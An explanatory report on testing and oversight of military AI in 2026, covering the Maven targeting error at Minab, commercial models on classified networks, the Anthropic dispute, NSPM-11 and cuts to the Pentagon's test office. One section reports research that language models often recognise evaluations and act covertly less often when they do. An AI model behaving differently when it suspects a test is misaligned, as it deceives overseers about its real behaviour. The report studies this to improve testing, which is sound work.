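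Some of the reported causes were decisions by senior leaders. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Work on proposed target lists took several minutes in Maven, when it had once taken staff hours. Hegseth had earlier cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine by then but not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

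Nobody has published evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The site was entered into the platform with the wrong classification, and the platform recommended it as a target for the first day of the campaign. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. If the contract did not require Maven to detect outdated records, the software may have met its specification.

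That would still leave a weakness in the design. A person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. Palantir added them quickly, which suggests that such a check was feasible before the war but does not prove that it would have caught this error. The check could not have used the 2019 note unless somebody had connected the analyst's tool to the platform.

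Albergotti makes a strong case that people were to blame. His sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since searching the internet or comparing satellite images could have revealed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with earlier American errors, including the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan. That attack killed at least 42 people two years before Project Maven began, which shows that armies can hit the wrong building without AI. The later account from the investigation complicates the view that people were to blame but does not overturn it, because officials also found that some staff had relied too heavily on the software.

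In September 2026 the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. These findings concern the attacker's duties and do not establish how much Maven contributed.

### Automation bias

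Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The officials who described the Minab inquiry pointed to the second error. They said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why the staff expected this.

If the software had no such function, the absence of a warning did not indicate whether the intelligence on a target was sound or years out of date. Staff who took the absence of a warning as approval would have checked less carefully than if they had worked from paper files, which everyone knows a person has to check.

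Kane and Chaudhry worry that people may defer to a language model's recommendation because it is fluently written and can come with exact coordinates and a priority number. A target with a score of 94 looks better supported than one marked "probably" by hand, even if both rest on the same old photograph.

Time pressure makes both forms more likely. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, with one person reviewing each target, they would have about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and less than three for 5,000. A reviewer with 14 minutes can open a recent satellite image and search for the site's name, but one with three can do little more than confirm that the record is complete. Central Command has not disclosed how many people reviewed the first day's list or how long they took. Some of those targets had gone through years of earlier review, but that helps only if somebody kept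 the records up to date.

A careful human check can still work well, but only if the reviewers have sources that the software did not use. The same was true for the staff who checked Lavender's selections. Stanley says he wants teams in which people and software catch each other's mistakes, and he argued in May that such teams could save lives.

### Learning from wartime use

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The military argues that it has evidence no laboratory could supply, based mainly on this statement and the experience of 13,000 targets.

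Use in war can expose faults that testing misses. Test engineers cannot reproduce an enemy who is fighting for survival and improvises new ways to hide. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing his own industry's systems, but tests against unhidden tanks would not have revealed the problem. Wartime use also reveals what happens when video feeds fail, when users are exhausted, and when thousands of people send requests at once or try things that no tester thought of. And if a person must approve each recommendation, that person has a chance to stop an error before it does harm, so commanders can reasonably field imperfect software sooner than a weapon that fires by itself.

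Using the software in a campaign shows how well it works only if somebody records what it recommended, what the user decided and what was actually at the target. Aerial footage can confirm that a missile destroyed a building, but it often cannot show who had been using the building. The Minab error came to light because so many children were killed and because journalists could find the school online. If a strike hit an empty warehouse that had once stored weapons, it might be counted as a success and the error never discovered.

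During the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi describes the case of Barakat, who survived but lost an arm. Barakat says that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results, so it remains uncertain whether the vehicle was a threat. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but people judged it to be a threat, and if Barakat's account is true, they were wrong. An engineer could record the detection as a success without ever learning about the men inside.

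Shabibi also examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software was introduced. The rise is weak evidence that Maven caused harm, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed in the same period, and which strikes used Maven is still secret. But the findings do count against the assumption that better detection automatically makes a campaign safer.

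The Pentagon could check a random sample of the targets struck in the Iran campaign, a method that would also have suited SKYNET's flagged phones. If investigators examined 300 targets and found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of strikes had hit the wrong kind of target. Even 1 per cent of 13,000 would be 130 sites. The work would be slow, and many cases would remain unresolved because investigators could not visit most of the sites in Iran. The check would still be far more informative than waiting for the worst mistakes to reach the press.

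### What remains secret

Stanley said in May that his office was testing its algorithms diligently. That may well be true, and the detailed results could be sound, but the Pentagon has not published the test plans. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether testers tested the algorithms against old databases, missing images and sites that had changed from military to civilian use. Tests focused on recognising vehicles would have missed the main problem at Minab.

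It has also not released error rates by type of target. A single average can hide large differences, because a warship is easier to recognise than a command post in an office block. If Maven were right 95 per cent of the time on ships and 60 per cent on buildings, it would score 77.5 per cent in a test with equal numbers of each. The same software would be right only 63.5 per cent of the time in a campaign where nine out of ten targets are buildings and the rest are ships. Commanders need the separate figures to decide where to spend their reviewers' time. An enemy could use them to decide where to hide, which is a fair reason to keep the exact numbers classified.

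Results after updates are missing too. Palantir changed Maven after Minab, and the supply of language models is changing. A new model may summarise reports better on average but miss a kind of warning that the old one caught. The claim that the new checks have found anomalies comes from one unnamed person and does not include the number of targets examined, errors found or false alarms raised.

The Pentagon has also not disclosed how often users reject Maven's recommendations. That figure would be useful but easy to misread, because a rejection rate of 1 per cent could mean either that the software is excellent or that users approve nearly everything they see. Testers can tell which by planting deliberately wrong targets in an exercise, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and counting how many the users catch. If users catch 90 per cent of the planted errors, their approval is a real safeguard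 even if they reject only 1 per cent of all recommendations, but if they catch only 10 per cent, it adds little protection.

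## Commercial AI models on classified networks

When US forces attacked Iran in February 2026, the language model inside Maven was Claude, which Anthropic also sells to the public. Academics, rival companies and hobbyists start looking for faults in such general-purpose models within hours of release, so the models get far more outside scrutiny than SKYNET or the A-12 did. But the version on a classified network may differ from the one outsiders tested, and few people can find out how.

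### From public release to a secret network

A company trains a general-purpose model on its own computers, mostly on text and images from the internet, and tests it before release. To put the model on a classified network, the company or a cloud provider copies the weights and the software that runs them into a guarded data centre cut off from the public internet. The Pentagon grades data centres by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), while Levels 6 and 7 cover classified data. A security official must also grant an authority to operate.

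At this point the model can answer questions but has no military files to work from. An integrator such as Palantir connects it to databases and other tools, sets who may use it, and writes standing instructions that the software adds before every question.

Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of recent reports on a harbour. The software searches a database, picks ten reports and passes them to the model, which writes the summary. Public tests may have shown that the model summarises news articles accurately, but not whether the search will find the most important report, or whether the model can handle code names and source reliability grades.

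| What changes | What testers of the public version measured | What testers have to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: the model can search databases or start an action | Accuracy of answers in a chat | Whether it picks the right tool, and how much harm a wrong action does |
| Data: secret reports replace public documents | Summaries of news, law or science | Errors and omissions on real intelligence reports |
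| Instructions: the military writes its own | Behaviour under the company's instructions | Behaviour under the new ones, including when a user's request conflicts with them |
| Safeguards: the company loosens refusals or removes a filter | How often the model declines harmful requests | Which requests it now answers, and how well |
| Weights: the company trains the model further | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |

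If the weights are identical, some public test results also apply to the classified copy. A model that was good at Arabic or algebra will still be good at them, and a fault that outsiders find in the public version probably exists in the classified copy too. Outsiders are less likely to learn of faults found in the classified copy, because the company may not be able to see how people use it. Hundreds of Google employees raised a similar concern in the spring of 2026, when they urged their chief executive to refuse classified work. They warned that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

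The military has good reasons to want different safeguards. A public model may refuse to explain how a bomb's fuse works, which is sensible for most customers, but a bomb-disposal team needs that information. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

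OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that the signed contract did not contain it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that answer. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI supplied.

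If a company does reduce a model's refusals, testers should check that the model answers questions about fuses and that it still says when the evidence is too thin to answer. Intelligence analysts badly need those admissions, and training that discourages refusals might also discourage them, because both are ways of declining to answer.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January. He ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. He required that, within 180 days, contracts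 for AI services include standard language permitting "any lawful use".

The published part of the strategy names seven projects. One would use AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, is a website meant to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models at all classification levels. Further initiatives are in a classified annex, so the public does not know the full strategy.

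Hegseth mainly argued that the United States is in a race and that old software puts its forces at a disadvantage. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that barriers in testing, security approval and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

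Delay does have drawbacks. One official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that they could do in 20 minutes, using Claude on a home computer, what took four hours on government systems. This is a single anecdote about office work, but a commander whose staff lose hours to poor software also has less time to check targets.

Critics object that the strategy treats testing as an obstacle that officials can waive rather than a normal requirement. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" as a blocker, along with slow contracting and restrictions on sharing data. A defender could answer that the board cannot waive a statute, and that some of the requirements it removes may be redundant. For example, the strategy encourages offices to accept each other's security approvals, which saves time without dropping the original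 review.

The limit on the board's power leaves most test requirements for smaller programmes unprotected, because they are set by policy, not statute. OpenAI's prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, is far too small to count as a major programme. The under secretary who set up the board also supervises developmental testing, so the same person must ensure that tests are adequate and has been ordered to remove whatever slows fielding. The public record does not show which test requirements, if any, the board has waived.

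The strategy rewards speed in other ways. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, and future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and its effect on the mission. An exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI can have its funding reviewed. A project leader who stops to investigate a fault will therefore do worse on several measures. This raises *D*, the cost of the delay caused by reporting a fault, in the formula for the A-12 contractors.

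Other parts of the strategy could help testers. The digital office can order the release of departmental data to cleared people with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses its requests must justify the refusal within seven days. Programme managers must also obtain documentation that lets another company connect to an AI system without the main contractor's help. If the office used these powers for testing as well as development, cleared engineers could get real data much more easily than the analysts who waited two years for the A-12's cost reports.

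### From one vendor to eight

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But for a time, Claude was the only one of the most advanced models cleared for classified networks, according to OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called relying on one model a mistake, arguing that a supplier can fall behind its rivals even if it never has a dispute with its customer.

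On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put several companies' AI on its classified networks. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, listed seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Los Angeles Times listed the same seven plus Oracle. The Pentagon may have added Oracle after the first reports appeared, though neither account explains the difference.

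The eight agreements do not necessarily put eight new models into use. OpenAI had already made its deal earlier in the year, and a Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are best known in this market for renting out computing power. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which developers use to build agents, and does not cover its chips.

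The terms probably differ as well. The announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use". Michael said that month that guardrails were negotiable and that the companies had different views on them, though The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same conditions as OpenAI. A person familiar with Nvidia's agreement said it required uses to respect civil liberties and constitutional rights. OpenAI said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes decisions automatically. Legal experts doubted that such commitments mean much unless the contract spells them out.

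Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace a bad model and to compare answers. If two models summarise the same reports and only one mentions a school, an analyst has a reason to read the originals. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because companies train them on much of the same public text. Having several suppliers also adds testing. Four models, each updated six times a year, would need 24 rounds of testing a year, about one every two weeks, and each round would have to cover the tools and data that the model uses.

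### The dispute with Anthropic

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the military began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

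The Pentagon argued that no supplier should come between commanders and a tool they depend on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two limits concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he also considers today's most advanced AI not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Testers could examine that technical claim for a particular weapon and mission, but the public argument was mostly about who should decide.

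On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump and Hegseth announced penalties against Anthropic. Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

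Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against one designation, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

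Much of the disagreement in Washington was over the word "manipulate" in the law, which concerns people who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a system, whatever the motive. On that reading, Anthropic's openness about its restrictions was no defence.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

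Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was a risk, and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition. The two sides may be describing different versions of the terms, but outsiders would need to see the drafts to know.

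The replacement of Claude matters for testing regardless of who wins in court. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Any evidence from the first weeks of the Iran campaign about how well Maven's language model worked therefore concerns a model that Maven no longer uses. Michael said that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. User preference and speed are worth measuring, but neither shows how often the new models fail to mention a doubt about a target.

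The dispute may also affect what companies tell their military customers. A supplier that thinks its model is too unreliable for some task can prohibit that use, or allow it and warn the buyer. Prohibiting it looks riskier after the September ruling. Suppliers can still give warnings, since the judges were concerned with restrictions, but a warning only offers protection if an official acts on it.

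### Training models on classified data

When a user asks a model about a secret report, the software gives the model the report's text along with the question. This does not normally change the model's weights, so the model does not learn from the report. Training on the report would change the weights, and the model could then draw on the information without being given the text.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes plans that the Pentagon was discussing in March 2026. A company would place a copy of its model in an accredited data centre and train it there. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department planned to try models trained on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, before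 using classified data. The public record does not show whether training on classified data has begun.

Public text contains little about how a particular radar behaves or how intelligence officers write, so a commercial model trained on classified military reports might misread fewer of them. But the training would invalidate most of the tests done on the public version, and only people with access to the classified data could fully test the retrained model. The company's own safety researchers might be unable to examine it if they lacked clearances.

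Controlling who sees what would also be harder. The access checks missing from the early NGC2 prototype apply to individual files. They can't restrict what a trained model learned from a particular report, because that information is spread across many weights. If a model trained on Top Secret reports answers a question from someone with a Secret clearance, it may reveal information that person is not cleared to see. The safest rule is to restrict the whole model to people cleared for everything in its training data, which also reduces the number of people who could test it.

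Correcting errors would be difficult too. If a database wrongly lists a school as a naval facility, someone can correct the entry, but that does not change the weights of a model that has already learned the wrong label. Engineers can retrain the model, or make it look up the current record before answering, but they then have to test whether the old label still appears in its answers.

### The June 2026 memorandum (NSPM-11)

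On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It rescinded President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and the guidance attached to it.

NSM-25 had directed the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, to test at least two advanced models before their public release, if the companies agreed. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) describes this requirement and a plan for classified tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These tests covered dangers that a public model might create, so a model could pass them all and still summarise intelligence badly.

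The accompanying framework dealt more with the government's own use of AI. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, the framework banned some uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent. The text supports that objection, although Trump did order officials to issue a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and to keep it consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for other government systems.

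NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Agencies must also carry out "rigorous" measures for security and functionality, including testing.

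The contract terms prohibit any company from having the ability to disable or degrade a system that the military depends on, or to make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump's administration had the Anthropic dispute in mind, but the rule on changes is also useful for testing, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, approves of making assurance a contract term and of giving the government its own means of testing. He also calls the standard precise, which seems generous because the memorandum sets no acceptable failure rate, does not require testers to be independent of the buying office, and leaves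 others to define the "given conditions." Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity between the memorandum and Biden's policy than the administration admits, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

The order is also in some tension with the January strategy. Although a presidential memorandum is not a statute, a Pentagon board presumably cannot set aside the president's instruction to test. It might still waive the department's own detailed rules on how much testing is enough. NSPM-11 creates no enforceable rights, so nobody outside the government can use it to sue over a skipped test.

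Trump gave the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The public record does not show whether they met the deadline. They had to send the methods to two White House officials for review before any publication, and parts may be classified, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they missed it.

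The Pentagon fielded models before the standard methods were ready. By 3 October it had announced the eight classified agreements, replaced Claude in Maven, and added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. It had older guidance and may have tested all of these carefully, but outsiders lack a common standard for judging the tests. A second classified annex, due 90 days after NSPM-11, may contain further requirements or exceptions.

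### What 300 trials can show

Suppose that a team has a few days to test a new model. It gives the model 300 tasks, checks every answer and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent, as it would be if a check of 300 strikes in the Iran campaign found no failures. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

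The Pentagon wants to give AI models to three million people. If each of them used a model once a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Actual use has been smaller. OpIndia reported that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If the total was 50 million, that is roughly 330,000 a day, and a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about 3,300 failures a day.

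Doubling the number of trials halves the bound. The table assumes three million uses a day and five minutes for a reviewer to check each answer.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate | Time to check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 30 | 25,000 hours |

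Fifteen full-time reviewers could check 30,000 answers in about a month, so a serious test is possible on a 30-day schedule, but only if the team has its tasks, reviewers and access permissions ready before the model arrives.

Short tests are good at catching common faults but can miss rare ones. A model that failed 5 per cent of the time would have almost no chance of passing all 300 trials. A model that failed once in 1,000 uses would have a 74 per cent chance of passing, and would then fail about 3,000 times a day.

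The calculation assumes that the 300 tasks are a random sample of what users will ask, with the same data, tools and instructions. It also assumes that the trials are independent, that reviewers spot every failure, and that the model stays the same afterwards. Real tests often break these assumptions. Engineers may write tidy questions where users write vague ones, or reviewers may miss an omission in a fluent summary. Because a model tends to repeat a mistake on similar questions, its failures may come in clusters, with thousands on one day and few on the next.

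The bound is also much looser for any single kind of task. If the 300 trials cover ten kinds of work equally, each kind gets only 30, and even if no errors occur, the upper bound for each is about 9.5 per cent. That may be tolerable for drafting travel forms, where the user will probably notice a mistake, but not for summarising the evidence on a target. A sensible team would run most of its trials on the tasks where errors do the most harm.

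### Models that recognise tests

The calculation is also valid only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A drone video detector cannot tell the two apart, but a language model may recognise an artificial question because its training data includes thousands of tests, as well as articles about tests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models read 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and estimated how likely each was to be a test. If one example of each kind were picked at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher probability about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of agents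 using tools than on ordinary chats, which is discouraging for a military that wants to use agents.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) looked for covert actions by OpenAI models, such as withholding information from a user. They found causal evidence that the models acted covertly less often when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often. None of this work tested models on classified networks or showed that every model performs better whenever it recognises a test. Many failures, such as misreading an abbreviation, probably have nothing to do with test awareness.

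Even so, the effect on a small test could be large. Suppose a model recognises 240 of the 300 trials as tests and never fails in those. Only the other 60 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. If those 60 are otherwise representative, and users' real requests never look like tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to almost 5 per cent, or about 146,000 failures in three million daily uses.

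The Pentagon has an advantage over public testers because it holds years of real requests and reports. Testers could replay last month's work, with the original files and typing errors, and compare the model's answers with what analysts later established. They could also run a new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing users its answers. Because those requests would be real, the model would have no artificial questions to recognise as a test. Both methods need testers with permission to read the files, and enough time to learn which answers were right.

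## The Pentagon's test office after the cuts of 2025

Contractors and programme offices both want their systems in service, so neither is well placed to judge whether a system is ready. For the largest programmes, Congress gave that job to the Pentagon's test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the operational tests that the armed services run. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian positions to 30.

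### What the law requires before full production

Congress created the office in 1983, after the Senate voted for it 91 to 5. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two members of Congress trace that vote to scandals over weapons testing. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. In 1986 Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see what an enemy's weapons would do to it. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) links that change to claims that Army officials had misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle.

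The central rule applies when a major weapon moves from small early batches to full production. The director must first approve the plan for operational tests. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in war. Afterwards the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not make its final decision on full production until Congress's defence committees have received that report.

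The director cannot veto a purchase. The Pentagon's leaders can still buy a weapon after reading a damning report, but Congress will see the same report. This reporting rule did not help with the A-12, which never reached operational testing.

Tying test results to full production also suits tanks better than software. A tank factory has to expand before it can supply the whole army, which gives Congress a natural moment to demand test results. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a prototype can spread to thousands of people before anyone makes a decision comparable to approving full production. The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025, ten months before the Pentagon ordered that it become a programme of record.

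### Programmes outside the rule

Only major programmes have to follow the rule, and the $40 million launcher detector from the earlier example is far too cheap to count as one. The legal definition also excludes middle-tier programmes and highly sensitive classified ones, whatever they cost. The director may choose to oversee programmes in either group. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the test office dated 30 June, asks whether Congress should make some form of oversight compulsory for both.

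The larger gap in oversight that outsiders can measure is in the middle tier. In the 2024 fiscal year the office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of middle-tier programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was following 15 of about 110. The office's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Their concern does not establish that any service has done so.

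A middle-tier programme outside the test office's oversight may still be tested well. The Army's Test and Evaluation Command, for example, assessed NGC2 during its exercises. But the command answers to the Army, which wants the network, and no law requires it to send Congress an independent assessment before the Army equips more divisions.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the test office's last before its website changed, gives some idea of how little public reporting there is on military AI. Its chapters on Army programmes and on programmes that serve the whole department have no separate entries for Maven or NGC2. NGC2's absence is understandable, because it was a two-month-old prototype when the reporting year ended in September 2025, but Maven had been in use for years.

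### How the office oversees secret programmes

The test office keeps a list of programmes under oversight and publishes it jointly with the under secretary for research and engineering. The list omits highly classified and sensitive programmes, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's page about it, *Test and Evaluation Oversight List*. Officials instead notify the armed services directly that such a programme is subject to oversight.

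A secret programme's absence from the list is therefore no evidence that the test office has ignored it. If the director chose to oversee the launcher detector, the Air Force would receive a notice, and an action officer would join the programme's access list. She would read the test plan in a guarded room and might object that every test flight was over desert. The law entitles the director to any Pentagon records needed for this work. The public would see nothing whether or not the director chose oversight.

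For the same reason, a shorter published list doesn't show whether the number of secret programmes under oversight has fallen, risen or stayed the same. GAO's auditors examined oversight of classified programmes, but their public summary doesn't give the number of programmes.

### The order of May 2025

Hegseth signed the order on 27 May. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) allowed the office 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff, as an internal study had recommended. At most one civilian could be a senior executive, the civil service's equivalent of a general. Hegseth also replaced the acting director and ended all contractor support within seven days.

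The office issued six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October 2025. In November, a temporary spending law paused such dismissals across the government. GAO's figures for authorised civilian positions show where the cuts were made. The totals are sums of GAO's rows.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
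| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times dates the recovery to 45 positions to September 2025, which is consistent with the January date if the number held until then. The recovery was uneven: cyber assessment got nearly all of its positions back, but land warfare still had only about a quarter of its earlier number. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which, judging by its name, was the part most likely to handle questions about testing AI.

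Published accounts of the cut use three different starting figures. The May column adds up to 89. Other parts of the same audit, as quoted in the letter from Warren's office, give 126 authorised civilian positions before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that the office had filled 106 of those. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total of 94, with 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

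Much of the difference between 94 and 126 exists because the first figure counts people, including those in uniform, and the second counts civilian positions, including empty ones. Counting only civilians actually in the office, the two accounts still differ, at 82 and 106. Some civilians at the office worked for the armed services, and Hegseth's order sent them back. If the lower counts leave them out, that could explain both this gap and the one between 126 and 89, but this is a guess.

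The percentage cut depends on the starting number. Civilian positions fell by 76 per cent if the office began with 126, and by 66 per cent if it began with 89. Total staff fell by 52 per cent if the office went from 94 people to the 30 civilians and 15 military staff in the order. That total of 45 is easy to confuse with the 45 civilian positions of January 2026, but the match is a coincidence.

### What the auditors found

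Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They said the office now lacked expertise in fields such as electronic warfare, which covers jamming and deceiving an enemy's radars and radios. GAO concluded that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

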